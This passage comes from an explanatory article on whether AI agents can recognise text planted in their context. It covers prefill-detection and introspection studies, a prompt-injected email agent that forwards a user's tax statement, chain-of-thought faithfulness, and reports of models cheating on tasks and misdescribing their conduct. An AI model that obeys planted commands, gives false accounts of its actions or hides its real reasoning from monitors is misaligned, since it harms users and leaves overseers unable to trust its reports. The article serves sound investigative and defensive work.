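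In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied this check in Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a question, examine its answer and judge whether researchers had written its beginning.

The 50% is only what the researchers told the model, and they report no overall accuracy. They chose five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, and in those areas the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. Because of that choice, these figures don't show how often the model would detect a prefill in general.

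The more informative experiments altered the model's stored states. As a model reads a question, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them while it writes. In one experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and let it answer freely. They replaced the stored results for that prompt with those for a request to describe haggis, and the model labeled its own answer as prefilled. They produced these false alarms in all eight subject areas they tried, though the timing of the replacement mattered in some.

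The researchers could also hide a real prefill. When they started the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", the model detected the prefill. When they then swapped in the stored results from the haggis question, detection failed. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict dropped below 1% in four of the five areas and to 16% in the fifth.

The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. The model therefore seems to reach its verdict by comparing, at the last moment, what the question had led it to intend with what the answer contains.

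In one transcript, the model correctly detected a prefill and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The researchers' instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. But swapping the model's stored states reversed its verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so the explanation may have been wrong even though the verdict was right.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that each of five models was more certain about the next word when it read its own answers than when it read another model's. An investigator with access to a model's probabilities could measure this sign of recognition directly, without asking the model anything. The tests used simple questions, though, and the researchers don't know whether the pattern holds in an agent's context, where the model's words alternate with emails and tool results.

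### Replications and disputes

Lindsey's study is better known for another test, in which the model has to report whether it detects an "injected thought". Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with essentially no false positives. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection rates and no false positives.

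Other researchers dispute what such results mean. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. Four downloadable models often reported internal tampering in these trials, even when told to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. This matters for injected instructions because the models misidentified the source of an influence that came from text they had just read.

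Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection result in large open models, but found that these models couldn't reliably identify the planted concept and tended to make up a common, concrete one instead. *Introspection or entropy*, a LessWrong post on 14 downloadable models, attributes the effect to how confident a model already was in answering yes or no. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed replication, though it tested only two concepts.

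All these objections concern the injected-thought test, not the forced-word test. The work on Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to replicating the forced-word test. It used a different company's model and a different way of altering the internal states, but Lindsey was an author of both studies.

### An obedient agent writes its own tool call

Suppose a model could detect every prefill and never made a false accusation. An investigator who asked it about the forwarded tax statement would learn the following:

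| How the send_email call got into the record | Correct answer to "Did you write this?" | Whose goal it served |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acted on the accountant's remark | Yes | The user's |
| The assistant obeyed a command in a planted email | Yes | The attacker's |
| Somebody inserted the call under the assistant's name | No | That person's |

A perfect answer would show whether the model produced the call, which is one condition for the agent having planned the action itself. It would not distinguish the accountant's remark from the planted command. In Leong's memory attack, the agent saved the attacker's false rule itself, so it would be right to recognise the note as its own.

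Lindsey's experiment suggests that a hijacked agent would readily accept the call as its own. The model disowned "bread" because nothing it had computed beforehand pointed to that word. A planted email is in the context before the agent writes the call, so the agent's internal state should already point towards sending the statement. The attacker uses ordinary text to produce an effect similar to the one Lindsey produced by altering activations.

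### How often a model identifies the text that moved it

It is therefore useful to ask what led the agent to act and whether it would know. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for prefills. Opus had chosen the same option for all seven wordings of each question, so if it switched after the researchers inserted text for the other option, the text almost certainly caused the switch.

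With inserted reasoning, Opus switched its answer in about 51% of trials. In 11% of all trials, it both switched and said afterwards that some of the text wasn't its own, so it reported the insertion in only about one in five of the trials where it switched. That share was about a third for inserted openings and 6% for inserted earlier replies. These rates come from a direct question that described the attack. An agent asked only why it had done something would probably do worse.

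Models almost never mention tampering unprompted. When Wang and colleagues asked the 14 models only to continue a conversation in which one reply had been replaced, fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. In about 48% of the runs that showed an agent misbehaving, Opus 4.5 said without prompting that the earlier actions were wrong, but most of the models tested did so in less than 10% of these runs.

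Even a model that rejects planted text may give a false account of where it came from. Wang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus 4.5 abandoned the planted position in 493 cases, but almost none of these continuations said that somebody else had written it. When Opus objected openly, it blamed the question or itself. In one case, the researchers planted a reply saying that it was immoral to wake a niece for school. Opus reversed this position but treated the reply as its own, writing, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

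A model's description of its own conduct can be unreliable even when nobody has inserted any text. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models whether they had done anything suspicious during tasks in which they had tried to cheat. Models that acknowledged the actions often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called its behaviour acceptable in one published answer and unacceptable in another.

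Singh et al. cite a long line of psychological research in which people invent explanations for their own behaviour. Because He et al. worried that hijacked agents might do the same, AttriGuard never asks an agent for its reasons.

### Reasoning written before the action

A reasoning trace should be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it while deciding what to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that developers mostly train reasoning models on their final answers and don't directly correct the reasoning. A trace may therefore contain things that training discourages a model from putting in its answer, such as an intention to misbehave. METR relied on traces for its account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

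A trace is only as reliable as it is faithful, meaning how well it describes what actually produced the action. Wang and colleagues showed that a model's answer can contradict the reasoning in its trace. When they inserted reasoning for the option Opus had not originally preferred, Opus still returned to its original preference in 48.6% of trials. In about 35% of those cases, it did not acknowledge the switch.

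For example, the researchers inserted reasoning that favoured knitting a scarf over folding origami. Opus finished the thought by suggesting that yarn might be more enjoyable to work with than paper, then chose origami on the next line. Someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong answer. The case is somewhat artificial because the researchers wrote most of the reasoning and had to put it in the visible reply instead of Opus's normal reasoning channel.

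### A sincere but mistaken reason

Even a faithful explanation may not reveal that an agent followed injected instructions. Attackers often succeed by giving the agent a reason to act, and the agent may then report that reason accurately. The agent in *AgentDrift*'s banking example was probably honest when it cited a security requirement, but the attacker had invented the requirement.

The assistant's trace might contain any of these explanations for sending the tax statement (the wording is invented):

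| What the assistant wrote | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| "This email tells AI assistants to forward the newest tax statement, so I will." | It obeyed the planted command and named its source |
| "The user has asked me to forward the tax statement." | It obeyed a planted command that claimed to come from the user |
| "The accountant never received the statement, so sending it would help." | It acted on the accountant's remark, or it obeyed the planted command and found a more respectable reason |

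The explanation that names the email is strong evidence of an injection, because an assistant would rarely invent such a command and the investigator can look for it in the email. The investigator can check the explanation that credits the user against the user's messages. The explanation about the accountant is the hardest to interpret, because both the remark and the planted command may have been in the context, and the remark provides an innocent reason for the same tool call.

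A trace that doesn't mention a planted command is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose hijacked agents mentioned the planted text only one time in five, as Opus did with inserted reasoning, and other agents never mentioned any. In the earlier example, the forwarded statement had a 65% probability of coming from an injection, and a trace with no mention of a command would lower that only to about 60%. The real rate for injected instructions could be much higher or lower than one in five, and it probably varies with the model and the attack.

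The value of traces also depends on how developers train their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning promising but fragile. It recommends that developers test how faithful their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for overseeing AI systems.

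An investigator who can re-run the agent can test the reason it gives. For example, the assistant may have written in its trace that it sent the statement because of the accountant's remark. The investigator can remove the planted command and restart the assistant from a point before that reasoning. If it no longer sends the statement, the remark wasn't enough to explain what it did.
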